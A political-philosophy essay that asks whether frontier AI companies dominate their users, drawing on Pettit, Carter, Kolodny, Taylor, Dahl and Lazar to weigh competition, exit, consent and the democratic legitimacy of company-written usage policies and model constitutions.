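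Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a clear example. In it, Anthropic described the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous and pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

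The change may have been wise. If one company pauses while its competitors carry on, the world may be no safer and the most careful developer may fall behind. But the third premise concerns only who could make the change. A company can release itself from a pledge of this kind, so the pledge limited Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic kept it. People who had relied on it had no vote on the new version and could not go to court to defend the old one.

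A defender could reply that reputation is a check, and Pettit allows that disgrace can restrain the powerful without any law. Anthropic presents itself as a careful company, so breaking a well-known promise about safety harms its reputation. The prospect of that harm was evidently not enough to save this promise. It may still be enough to prevent worse things, and one episode is too little evidence to judge how strong the check is. OpenAI's contract with Cursor was a firmer, though modest, limit because OpenAI could not extend its time to cancel by announcing a new policy.

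Hamilton gives two reasons to doubt that users could protect themselves by leaving. First, leaving can be very hard when a company's products are part of everyday work. Second, people who leave still live among those who stayed, under the politicians those people elected and the laws those politicians passed. The second reason holds even when leaving is easy, but it depends on the company having a real influence on what the people who stayed believe.

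### Whether unused power matters

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree with Pettit that slavery makes people unfree but deny that explaining why requires a new definition of freedom. In their view, other people make a person unfree only by preventing her from doing things, and how free she is overall depends on how probable such prevention is.

On this view, power can reduce freedom even when it is never used. Moen illustrates this with an example from Hillel Steiner, who holds a similar view. A woman sits in a room with an open door, and a man outside will lock it if she gets up. She is not free to leave, even if she never tries. Likewise, a supplier that would cut off any customer who criticised it has already made its customers less free, including those who have nothing to criticise.

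Carter and Kramer can also account for flattery, because they measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her. A customer of the touchy supplier can criticise it today or use its service next month, but not both. If there is only a 30% chance that the supplier would retaliate, she has lost less freedom than if retaliation were certain. A slave who keeps his master friendly by flattering him has lost every combination that includes being rude to his master. Their account therefore avoids the result that Pettit found absurd, that flattery could make the slave free.

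For these reasons, Carter and Kramer expect the two theories to agree about how free people are in practice. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says this could be because domination is just a kind of probable prevention, or because the two are separate but usually occur together. Moen concludes that Carter and Kramer are right about Pettit's version of the theory, since the protections Pettit wants would also increase freedom as they measure it.

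The theories lead to different conclusions when the powerful party is truly kind and expects no flattery. The benevolent supplier is like Kramer's gentle giant, who could easily rule his neighbours but has no wish to. Kramer thinks the neighbours have lost almost no freedom, because the giant is so unlikely to interfere.

To see what is at issue, compare two suppliers, each with a 1% chance of cutting off a given user in any year. One means well and has no legal duty to go on serving her. The other has such a duty, but the courts do not always enforce it. For each of them,

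chance of a cutoff = chance that the supplier wants one × chance that it goes ahead if it wants one

The figures might look like this:

| Supplier | Wants to cut the user off | Goes ahead if it wants to | Yearly chance of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning, no legal duty | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Less well-meaning, under an imperfectly enforced law | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Over ten years, a user of either supplier has about a 9.6% chance of losing the service. Carter looks at the last column and ranks the suppliers equal. Pettit cares much more about the third column, because nothing would stop the well-meaning supplier from cutting off a user if it wished to, while something would usually stop the other supplier.

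Pettit's supporters can point out that wishes change. If each company gets a new owner determined to cut the user off, her chance of losing the service rises to 100% with the first supplier but only 20% with the second. Carter can answer that the 1% should already include the chance of a new owner, in which case adding this danger separately would count it twice.

Other reasons for preferring the supplier bound by law can be answered similarly. A court might award the user compensation, but then she is better off because of the money. She might worry less, but a user who trusts the well-meaning supplier worries just as little. Once the risk, the money and the anxiety are equal, the only remaining reason is the idea that she should not have to rely on another party's goodwill for something important. Some people find that idea compelling in the case of the kind master and others do not, and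 calculating the risk will not settle their disagreement.

The comparison with slavery may also make the argument seem stronger than it is. A master controls nearly everything in a slave's life, and the law supports him if the slave tries to leave, whereas an AI supplier controls one service. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how many obstacles the holder of power faces and how long its advantage will last. He also concedes, surprisingly, that an agent's ability to interfere can vary with how congenial it finds intrusion. If managers are less able to abandon a customer because they would hate to do it, then goodwill reduces domination after all, at least a little.

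Carter and Shnayderman raise a different objection in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone is always unfree, since almost any passer-by could trip them up. Pettit answers that the interferer must be able to act without serious consequences, and passers-by can expect to face them. According to Moen, when asked how likely those consequences must be, Pettit says that people have to judge case by case. His theory therefore involves probability too, in the chance that the power holder would face consequences for interfering. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit say that the theory is not hostile to probability and that institutions should make non-domination as probable as they can.

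In practice, someone who agrees with Carter will often want enforceable limits on AI companies too. A law that courts have enforced for years is easier to predict than a company's goodwill, which nobody can measure precisely and a new chief executive can quickly change. But Carter would give up the legal limits if the company could somehow prove that it was just as safe without them, whereas Pettit would still keep them.

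### Inferior standing

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that Pettit has misidentified the complaint. One of his arguments is that a large enough group of a person's neighbours could join forces and overpower her, along with any police who came to help. If uncontrolled power is enough for domination, her neighbours already dominate her, and no law can prevent it.

Pettit replies that people who could unite but have not done so are only a potential group. They have no plan and no way to decide together. An AI company is an actual group, with directors, staff and a procedure for deciding whom to serve. So the objection may weaken Pettit's general theory, but it does not show that a company's power over its customers is harmless.

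Kolodny argues that uncontrolled power cannot be all that is wrong with having a master. Most people would resent having a master, but they do not resent their neighbours for being able to form a mob, which is also uncontrolled power. Kolodny calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of two others, a wish to be safe from invasion and a wish not to be anyone's inferior. A kind master's slave may be perfectly safe from invasion, but he is still his master's inferior.

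Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends the republicans by limiting domination to power that rests on a lasting inequality between the parties. Under this definition the mob does not dominate, since the neighbours have no such advantage. Kolodny answers that a theory of this sort is no longer about interference but about social hierarchy, like his own.

The choice between Pettit and Kolodny affects which AI companies are most open to objection. Kolodny holds that only human beings can be one another's superiors and inferiors, and Pettit reports that Kolodny considers ranking a person below a company a kind of category mistake. On this view, a customer cannot complain that she is OpenAI's inferior, but she might complain about a founder who controls his company outright and personally decides what its models will say to her. Kolodny's complaint is therefore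 strongest against a company that one person controls, while for Pettit a company with a thousand shareholders and a careful board can dominate its customers just as thoroughly.

The benevolent supplier is also less objectionable on Kolodny's account. As Pettit reads him, inferiority exists only if the people involved notice it, so the stronger party can end it by neither using nor endorsing its advantage, and the weaker party can end it by refusing to submit. If the supplier's owner doesn't act superior and his customers rarely think about him, they are not his inferiors. On Pettit's own account, the owner would still dominate them, even if they learned of it only years later.

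Kolodny has more to say about unequal access than Pettit does. In his hitchhiking example, drivers who stop only for white people leave black people with less power than their neighbours, although no driver interferes with anyone. When a company gives its best model only to a few approved partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it might not be interfering with the people left out. But if the model gives those partners much more power over others, people without it could object to their lower standing, even if they have never used the company's products.

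## Whether competition among several firms removes domination

Unlike the benevolent supplier, the leading frontier AI companies have rivals. If a customer can switch to another company whenever one treats her badly, it is hard to see how any of them dominates her. Some philosophers who share Pettit's idea of freedom therefore welcome competitive markets as a protection against domination.

### How leaving protects a buyer

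Pettit argued in *Freedom in the Market* (2006) that in a labour market that works well, a worker whose employer bullies him can find another job, so he is not "at the mercy of a master". Pettit was following Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers owes something to all of them but does not depend entirely on any one.

Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, develops this into a general argument, which runs as follows for a buyer and a seller.

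1. A seller dominates a buyer only if it can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity.
2. In a competitive market, she can leave any seller at little cost and do as well elsewhere.
3. A seller that mistreats her will therefore lose her trade, so it cannot do so with impunity.
4. So no seller in a competitive market dominates her.

Under perfect competition, with many sellers and buyers who can switch freely, a seller cannot choose its own price, because buyers will leave if it charges more than the going rate. Sellers may still make decisions on a buyer's behalf. At a Japanese restaurant, for example, a diner who orders omakase lets the chef choose her meal. Taylor thinks that the chef does not dominate her, because she expects to enjoy the meal, she could have eaten elsewhere, and she and the chef both understand the limits on what he will serve. Someone who lets an AI company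 decide how her assistant answers questions might be in the same position, if she could easily switch to another company.

Deutscher argues in *Competition and equality* that the same idea once shaped competition law. Smith thought trade had broken the power of the feudal lords. Once tradesmen no longer depended on one great landowner for their living, the landowners could no longer obstruct the courts or disturb the peace, and regular government became possible. In Deutscher's account, this view of liberty as independence influenced early American antitrust and the German "ordoliberal" thinkers behind European competition law, until the Chicago School replaced it with a narrower one. This helps explain why people expected competition law to protect democracy, since a magnate can defy the authorities more easily if thousands of people depend on him for their living.

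Smith's tradesman, however, is a seller with many buyers. In the AI market, the companies have his independence, because they can lose almost any one customer without much harm. A customer with only a few suppliers to choose from is less secure, and her protection depends on how well another supplier would serve her.

### Whether the theory condemns markets

Gerald Gaus, a classical liberal philosopher, thought that Pettit's theory was hostile to markets, and in *Backwards into the Future* (2002) he presents it as a critique of market society for an age that has given up on socialism. As Taylor reports the charge, Pettit holds that the power to interfere is enough for domination, and wealth always brings such power. Pettit also says that a seller interferes with a competitor by deliberately undercutting his prices to take his customers. Any entrepreneur who could ruin rivals this way would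 then dominate them, and hardly any market would be acceptable.

Taylor answers with a passage from Pettit's own book, in which Pettit argues that a seller who loses customers to a rival's price cut can lower his price in return, down to the competitive level, so nobody is permanently exposed to interference. Pettit adds the condition that there be no great differences in bargaining power.

Suppose an AI start-up cannot match a price cut because its competitor owns the data centres and can afford to lose money for three years. The start-up is then exposed to its competitor's power for as long as the competitor chooses. Gaus is right that Pettit's theory condemns this situation, but that is an objection to the theory only for someone who wants it to approve of every market. Taylor, who defends competitive markets, admits that real ones rarely come close to perfect competition. Frontier AI,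 where a handful of developers sell different products, is far from it.

*Freedom as non-domination and antitrust policies* questions whether monopolies dominate anyone and whether, if they do, republicans must favour aggressive antitrust in every case. The first doubt is reasonable for some monopolies. For example, a company with the only good model for restoring old photographs has little power over anyone's basic liberties.

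Pettit returned to the subject in 2021, in a response to *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021). In the dialogue, which Pettit approved, Mantzavinos imagines him at lunch with a student who complains that republicans have neglected markets and defends antitrust law as a limit on private power. Pettit argues in his response that a contract both sides entered willingly can still lead to domination when leaving becomes much more harmful to one side than to the other. His example is a worker without a union at a time of high unemployment, who puts up with treatment he would normally complain about. The employer has power over him without ever having to threaten dismissal.

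Thirty employers in that worker's town would not help him if none of them were hiring. Pettit responds that the state should regulate markets to prevent domination, in ways that depend on economic conditions and on how much people trust the state. He offers no fixed rule about how much competition a market needs.

### Five firms with the same rules

Suppose that five companies sell equally good models and that customers can switch between them easily and for free. A historian of terrorism wants to use a model to translate and sort old recruitment pamphlets. All five companies forbid the use of their models on extremist propaganda, with no exception for scholars. She can switch companies in an afternoon, but none of them allows the work she wants to do.

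Competition among AI companies gives a user some protection. If one company raises its price or blocks her account because she criticised it, she can move to another. She can choose the best terms available, but only from those the companies offer.

Whether the five companies dominate her depends partly on how they came to have the same rule. If they agreed on it, they are acting as a cartel, and it matters little that there are five of them. Pettit makes a similar point about nineteenth-century employers who could jointly blacklist a worker. Taylor's *Republicanism and Markets* gives a more recent example, in which Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit one another's employees. Their engineers nominally had several possible employers, but the agreement made it harder to use one as leverage against another.

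Freedom of contract can also lead to cartels. In 1897 Germany's highest court ruled that companies' freedom to make contracts included the freedom to form cartels. Germany had 385 cartels by 1905 and about 3,000 by 1925, according to Mantzavinos.

If a law required the rule, the historian's complaint would be against the legislature. The case is hardest if each company chose the rule independently, perhaps because it feared bad publicity. Then nobody decided to shut her out of the whole market, and any one company could let her in by changing its own rule. Excluding her takes five decisions, where a single supplier would have needed only one. That is an improvement, because the five companies may come to disagree, and one may see a business in serving scholars.

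But the companies may not disagree if they fear criticism from the same newspapers and copy one another's policies. A sixth company that did the same would not help the historian, but a good open-weight model that she could run herself would, even if every company kept its rule.

### Five firms that rent from the same suppliers

Companies with different rules may still depend on the same suppliers. Suppose that in any year each developer independently has a 10% chance of dropping a particular clinic as a customer. Some developers own their data centres, while the others all rent from one cloud company, which has a 1% chance of making its tenants drop the clinic.

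| Developers | Data centres | Chance that all drop the clinic by their own choice | Chance that the clinic has no supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Each has its own | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | One shared cloud | 0.001% | about 1% |
| 10 | One shared cloud | far below 0.001% | about 1% |

For a clinic that depends on frontier AI, two developers with their own data centres protect against domination about as well as ten that share a cloud. After the first few, adding developers to the same cloud hardly helps, because the remaining danger comes from the cloud company. Pettit would also ask whether anything stops the cloud company from using its power, such as a long contract with the developers or a law against discrimination.

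The real market is less fragile than the markets in the last two rows. Three companies dominate the cloud, and a developer can rent from more than one of them. Chip production is more concentrated, but a chip company cannot easily switch off chips it has already sold, even if it refuses new orders. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a customer very quickly.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, and the site was offline for about a month. Parler's users had no contract with Amazon, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Amazon's power over them was limited because Parler could find another host, as it eventually did. Similarly, a clinic that relies on a small AI developer is safer if the developer can switch cloud providers, which is harder when computing capacity is scarce.

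### The person who buys from none of them

A woman who never uses AI applies for warehouse jobs, and the employers screen applications with a model that gives hers a low score. Taylor's argument does not show that competition protects her from the model's developer, because it relies on sellers' fear of losing customers, and she is not a customer.

Competition may even make a job applicant's position worse. It pushes developers to serve the employers who buy their screening systems, and those employers' interests may conflict with hers. If employers value low cost and speed over fairness, they will choose the developer that offers cheap, quick screening.

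Having several developers can still help her in a different way. If twenty warehouses use the same model, one flaw may shut her out of all twenty jobs, which is less likely if they use different models. This protection depends on the models being different, so five developers that train similar models on similar data may provide little of it.

Customers who leave can end up in her position too. As Hamilton pointed out, they still live with the choices of those who stay.

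Taylor recognises that some people cannot protect themselves by leaving. Young children cannot choose new parents, and some elderly people have nobody else to care for them. He thinks both groups may need the state to supervise their care, or the elderly may need a right to a say in theirs. He is writing about families, but the job applicant has nothing to leave, so she cannot protect herself that way either. The same reasoning supports giving her some say in how employers use the model.

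### Domination without a master

Some philosophers think that people can be dominated even when they could leave any particular master. This is structural domination, subjection that arises from how an economy or society is arranged, without one identifiable master. Karl Marx argued in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a worker can leave any capitalist but must work for one of them to survive, so he belongs to the capitalist class and not to any one capitalist. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch revived the argument in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), a study of nineteenth-century American labour reformers. These reformers held that people without property were unfree because they had to sell their labour to some employer, even if they could choose which one.

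Applied to AI, the argument is that people who cannot work without a frontier model are subject to the power of the few companies that offer one, even if they can switch between them for free. Few people depend on frontier models that much yet.

Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), replies that only a person or an organised group can dominate anyone. Pettit's definition implies the same, because an economic arrangement has no will. On this view, poverty or a shortage of jobs can put a worker at his employer's mercy, but the employer is the one who dominates him.

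Defenders of the concept of structural domination can answer that economic arrangements differ from the weather because people make the rules of property and contract, some people profit from those rules, and legislatures could change them. But it is hard for them to say where structural domination ends. If every important limit that arises from the economy counts, a high price for bread after a bad harvest might count too, although nobody chose it and a new law could not produce more wheat.

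Taylor runs into a related problem. In a perfectly competitive market nobody can control prices, either alone or together, although prices affect everyone. He admits that some readers may find this result so odd that it counts against republicanism. He answers that a democratic public can choose to use markets, as it might use a lottery to assign school places, provided that it endorses, supervises and benefits from the arrangement. This goes some way towards the structural view, since participants are then free partly because they can leave one another and partly because they control the market's rules as citizens.

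An oligopoly falls between a monopoly and a perfectly competitive market. For Pettit, five developers that only watch one another are a potential group, like neighbours who could form a mob. Each developer may have power over customers who would find it hard to leave, but no single agent is responsible for a rule that all five happen to share. Taylor is stricter, saying that hospitals in the same city gain power over their nurses by coordinating pay, even if they do so only tacitly.

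The argument that nobody is in charge is weaker when a market has only five firms. Among thousands of small employers, one that pays far above the going wage may go bankrupt. A leading AI company has more room to differ from its rivals. It could exempt historians from its rule and stay in business, and the exemption would open the market to them. So even someone who thinks that domination requires an agent can hold each company responsible for keeping its own rule.

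### More firms, easier exit or more control

Taylor wants both more competitors and easier exit. He would combine strict competition law with generous public support, such as retraining, money for moving to another city, and a basic income that would let workers leave the labour market altogether. For AI customers, the nearest equivalents would be records they can take with them and help with the cost of switching.

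Making exit easier for some people can leave others worse off. Taylor gives the example of no-fault divorce, which lets either spouse end a marriage without proving misconduct. It freed many women, but it also let a husband threaten to leave a wife who had no income. Similarly, employees with the best prospects leave a bad employer first, and those who remain have less influence. If large insurers could switch AI suppliers easily and small clinics could not, the clinics might lose the allies whose complaints the supplier had to take seriously.

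Nien-hê Hsieh, a philosopher of business, argues that workers also need a right to contest decisions inside the company, because leaving is not always possible. Taylor accepts this for places like Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was nearly the only employer for decades. Elsewhere he prefers exit, because a union or regulator strong enough to control employers might itself dominate people. That is a reasonable worry about giving people more control, but people with nowhere better to go still lack the option of exit.

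The people in the three cases therefore need different things. The historian needs one company with a different rule, or a model she can run herself. The clinic needs suppliers that do not all depend on the same cloud, and it must be able to switch between them easily. More firms may help, but only if some of them have a different rule, in the historian's case, or use a different cloud, in the clinic's.

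The job applicant needs some control over the decision. According to Mantzavinos's dialogue, Pettit sets three conditions for citizens to contest a government's decisions. Citizens need a basis for the challenge, which requires openness about how officials decided. They also need a channel for raising it and a forum that can assess it and respond. Applied to hiring, these conditions would require the employer to tell her how the model affected its decision, give her a way to object, and have someone with the power to overturn the result review her objection. She would need this however many developers the warehouses could choose from.

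## Private rule-making without public authorisation

All five companies turned away the historian who wanted to work on recruitment pamphlets, although no legislature had forbidden it. She may understand why they are cautious and still want to know who gave them the right to make rules for her.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) develops this complaint for automated systems. He says that to govern is to choose the norms by which an institution runs, put them into effect and enforce them. His example is COMPAS, a program that informs American decisions about holding defendants before trial. Influencing bail decisions across many jurisdictions once required going through a legislature or the courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, can now do it by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness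 instead of another.

Chatbots refuse requests that break their makers' terms, and the makers describe this as aligning the model with human values. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar accepts that this is partly true, but he thinks the companies are also using the model to govern its users.

### What, how and who

Lazar puts three questions to anyone who holds governing power:

- What is it for? The power should serve good ends.
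- How does the holder use it? There should be limits, rules that people know in advance, like treatment of like cases, and ways to contest a decision.
- Who holds it? The holder should have a right to the power, which for governing power Lazar traces to democratic authorisation.

Even if a benevolent AI supplier wrote the best possible rules, there would still be an objection to who wrote them, because nobody authorised the supplier to do so. Similarly, a stranger who directs traffic perfectly at a busy junction does not have a police officer's authority.

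The supplier can partly answer the "how" question by itself, by publishing its rules, applying them consistently and giving reasons for its decisions. But Lazar also requires that the people affected, or their representatives, can challenge those in power and ultimately replace them. A complaints office that the supplier is free to close does not meet that condition.

Lazar cares about authorisation because power over others is in tension with their freedom, social equality and a community's ability to shape its own life. When citizens grant a power and can take it back, they have power over the holder, which restores some equality. He writes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator "just because he's a dictator".

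This sounds like Pettit, but Lazar rejects Pettit's idea of freedom. He measures freedom by the risk of wrongful interference, which is closer to Carter and Kramer's view. Someone who thinks a kind giant's neighbours have lost almost no freedom could therefore still accept Lazar's complaint, because it rests mostly on equality and self-government.

Lazar mostly assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson think it comes from governing well, and they would not object to a benevolent supplier's rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason for preferring democratic control to expert control. The first concerns bad consequences, such as increased inequality, which a good enough supplier would avoid. The second, which still applies to a benevolent supplier, is that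 imposing values on people may be wrong whatever the consequences. Lazar allows that a valuable enough goal could outweigh this second reason when there is no less objectionable way to reach that goal.

Lazar's best example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted smartphone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. The apps could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but prevented the apps from helping the staff who were tracing contacts by hand. Britain tried a centralised app and gave it up in June 2020. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance, but he argues that the health authorities of democratic countries should have decided how much privacy to trade for public health.

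### The documents that govern models

AI companies publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. They enforce these policies by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and suspending accounts. Some also publish a description of how the model should behave and train it to follow that description. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it since. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a shorter list of principles from 2023. Under both documents, the company's rules limit what businesses that build on the model can tell it to do, and those businesses can in turn restrict what users may ask of it.

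In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In its Model Spec, it promises not to let people use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Anthropic addresses its own power more directly by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. It asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether the process was fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the holder, and whether the holder acts openly.

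The tests of fair process, outside checks and openness are meant for coups and rigged elections, but they can also be applied to Anthropic's own rule-making. The company does well on openness, since anyone can read Claude's constitution. It won its position by selling a product that people wanted, which most people would call a fair process. It does worse on outside checks, because no court or electorate reviews the rules it writes. Claude's refusal to help a rogue executive would offer some protection, but Anthropic could train the next version to comply.

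Anthropic claims the final say over Claude's training and oversight because current laws and norms make it the responsible party, and it disclaims any special wisdom. This is a good reason for Claude not to choose a different overseer for itself. It is a weaker justification for setting rules for other people, just as a dog owner's legal responsibility for his dog does not entitle him to decide who may use the park.

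Each company can change its documents when it likes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. If a user loses her account and appeals, the company's own staff decide the appeal. When the model refuses a request, the user can only reword it or try another model. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board can overturn Facebook's decision to remove a post. The board's members are not Meta employees, although Meta set up the board and pays for it.

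Lazar welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its early principles, but noted that outsiders could not see how Claude applied them. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) likewise argues that reading the constitution will not tell a user why Claude refused her particular request. Abiri also objects that because a private company drafted the constitution, it did not come out of any community's arguments about what its members value. Better explanations of Claude's decisions would help only with the first problem.

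### Dahl's argument

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a general reason for doubting that owners alone should make a company's rules.

1. If an association must make decisions that bind its members, and the members are about equally qualified to judge them, the members have a right to govern it democratically.
2. This is what justifies democracy in the state.
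3. A company also makes decisions that bind the people who work in it, and they are about as qualified to judge those decisions as citizens are to judge laws.
4. So anyone who thinks democracy is justified in governing the state should think it is justified in governing companies.

Against the objection that workers can leave, Dahl argued that leaving a job could be as hard as leaving a town, and towns hold elections even though residents can move away.

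Dahl's argument was about workers, so applying it directly to AI would give votes to a few thousand employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. They might well write different rules, and staff who worry about harm would have more influence over their managers. But neither a vote among well-paid engineers in San Francisco nor a vote among shareholders would authorise rules for the historian.

A stronger version of this objection for AI starts from the hundreds of millions of users bound by a company's rules. They may know little about training models, but they can judge whether scholars should be allowed to work on extremist texts, since that mostly means weighing freedom against risk. Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, has published an essay that criticises the idea that technical know-how entitles large technology companies to decide alone how to release AI. Know-how matters for some decisions,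 such as who should receive a model's most dangerous cyber capabilities, but it gives a company no special standing on whether a chatbot should discuss euthanasia.

This version is weakest in its claim that the company's rules "bind" users. An employee must follow her employer's instructions for eight hours a day or lose her income. Most users have to follow an AI company's rules only while they are using its product, and they are no more members of an association than customers of the same shop are. Dahl's argument would fully apply to them only if losing access were like losing a job, which for now is true of few people.

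### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists also argue that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, regardless of membership. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal apply this principle to AI and conclude that the people AI affects should together decide the goals of its governance. The principle covers the woman who applied for warehouse jobs, even though she neither works for the developer nor buys from it.

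It also seems to cover far too much. Nozick asked readers to imagine four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Lazar accepts that if one person has power over another only because the other loves her, her choice lies entirely within her own sphere of freedom. A defender of AI companies will say that what a company builds lies within its sphere of freedom too.

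The best version of the principle is therefore narrower. It applies only to general rules that a powerful institution sets for many people on important matters, not to private choices that merely happen to affect others. It would cover an employer's use of a scoring model, because applicants must submit to the score to be considered, but not the tone in which a chatbot writes birthday poems.

Even the narrower principle is hard to apply across borders. A rule that a company writes in California also applies to a student in Nairobi. If Congress approved the rule, it would have the authorisation of American citizens but not hers. Kenya's parliament could authorise a rule for Kenya, but the company might then choose to leave the Kenyan market.

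People can have a say in a company's decisions without a seat on its board or public ownership. Erman and Furendal describe two ways to authorise a body to decide on others' behalf. Citizens can do it directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate the task, as states did when they gave the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law under the Geneva Conventions. Technology companies have no such mandate, and when they take part in making regulations they represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal accept that a company can promote democratic values such as transparency, but a company that does so is still not acting on anyone else's authority.

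### Consent to the terms

Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that users authorise a company's rules by agreeing to its terms when they open an account. First, consent means little without a reasonable alternative, and he does not think giving up the digital world is one. Second, a person cannot consent for somebody else, so the warehouse manager who clicked "I agree" did not consent for the people who would later apply to him for work.

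The point about alternatives is weaker for AI models than for digital life as a whole. Someone who dislikes Claude's rules can readily switch to a rival model, so their agreement to the terms has some weight. The historian's agreement has less, because all five companies offered her the same rule. In the benevolent supplier case, agreement means little for anyone who needs the best model, because only one company has it.

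Companies also tend to reserve the right to change their terms, so a user who agreed in March may not have seen the rules that apply in November. And consent, even when it is free and informed, lets a person accept or reject the terms but gives her no part in writing them. Someone who chooses to move to a town accepts its laws, but she would still feel cheated if it had no elections.

### Products and laws

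A company can also deny that it makes rules for anyone. It sells a tool that does some things and not others, much as a publisher can choose to print cookery books and leave out politics without needing public authorisation.

This is true of much of what the documents contain. The length of Claude's answers and ChatGPT's frequent use of bullet points are product design. But unlike a publisher, an AI company can monitor how customers use its model and suspend someone for using an ordinary function, such as translation, for a purpose it has forbidden.

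Software can also be stricter than law. Lazar discusses what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management, which means making unwanted conduct impossible instead of punishing it. A driver can break the speed limit on the way to hospital and explain herself to a judge, but she doesn't have that option if her car cannot exceed the limit.

Online copyright shows how a company's product decisions can change the law's practical effect. Governments generally protect platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. The platforms built software to find it, and because missing pirated material could cost them money, they predictably remove lawful material too. Lazar says they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authority. A company that makes its model refuse lawful research requests to avoid a scandal narrows the law in a similar way.

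A company's rules are more like law when no one else will do what the company refuses. A rejection by one publisher among many is an editorial decision. But if a country had only one printing press, its owner's taste would decide what people could read, whether or not he called his decisions product design.

### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues against calls for more public participation in AI. He claims that such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, takes so many resources that it causes injustices, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt these calls.

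The objection about legitimacy applies most directly to Lazar. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reports Himmelreich's argument that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or a scheme of cooperation that people are part of could justify it, but he finds that AI adds none of these. An algorithm in a courtroom is coercive, but the court was already coercive. The pervasive effects come from the society around the technology, and AI does not draw people into any new cooperation.

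Maas and Moreno Inglés contest the claims about coercion and effects. They say people are forced to live under AI systems once hospitals, banks and courts rely on them. They also say the technology cannot be separated from society in the way Himmelreich's argument requires, because designers build values into it, for example when they decide what counts as fair.

The reply about coercion uses the word too broadly. In the same sense, everyone is forced to live with electricity, and the point concerns AI in general, so it does not show that any one company's usage policy coerces anybody. The reply about values is better. Even if society shaped the data, someone at a private company chose COMPAS's definition of fairness, and different defendants might have been released under another definition. Maas and Moreno Inglés do not address the point about cooperation. They also concede that participation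 is expensive, and they want representatives of the affected groups to take part instead of everyone.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments of this general kind. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and object mainly to dismissing it too soon.

Himmelreich's proposal conflicts with Lazar's view less than his title suggests. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. On that view, the historian should take her complaint to a better regulator rather than to a citizens' panel at OpenAI. This would be one way to answer the "who" question.

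Legislatures can already overrule AI companies, which raises a difficulty for Lazar. If they choose not to, a company might claim that their silence authorises its rules. Silence does permit a company to trade, but it is harder to read as a decision to let the company determine what historians may study, particularly if legislators never discussed the matter. Lazar thinks that governments have left large parts of digital life ungoverned, and that only the companies will fill the gap in the near future. People may be glad that the companies do so and still want public authorities to take over.

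### Public input into model rules

Technology companies often say that they are democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the phrase: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and shared control over how AI is governed. The benevolent supplier makes AI widely available and could also share its profits, without giving anyone else control.

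Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, compared their answers with its Model Spec and made some changes to it.

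These exercises suggest that ordinary people can produce usable rules, which is some evidence against the worry that public participation leads to worse decisions. But like the patients in Maas's example, the participants had only as much say as the companies allowed. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial labs, found the same pattern more widely. The labs' approach to participation was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide anything. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, which classes consultation without influence as tokenism. In their view, real control would include the power to refuse a system altogether.

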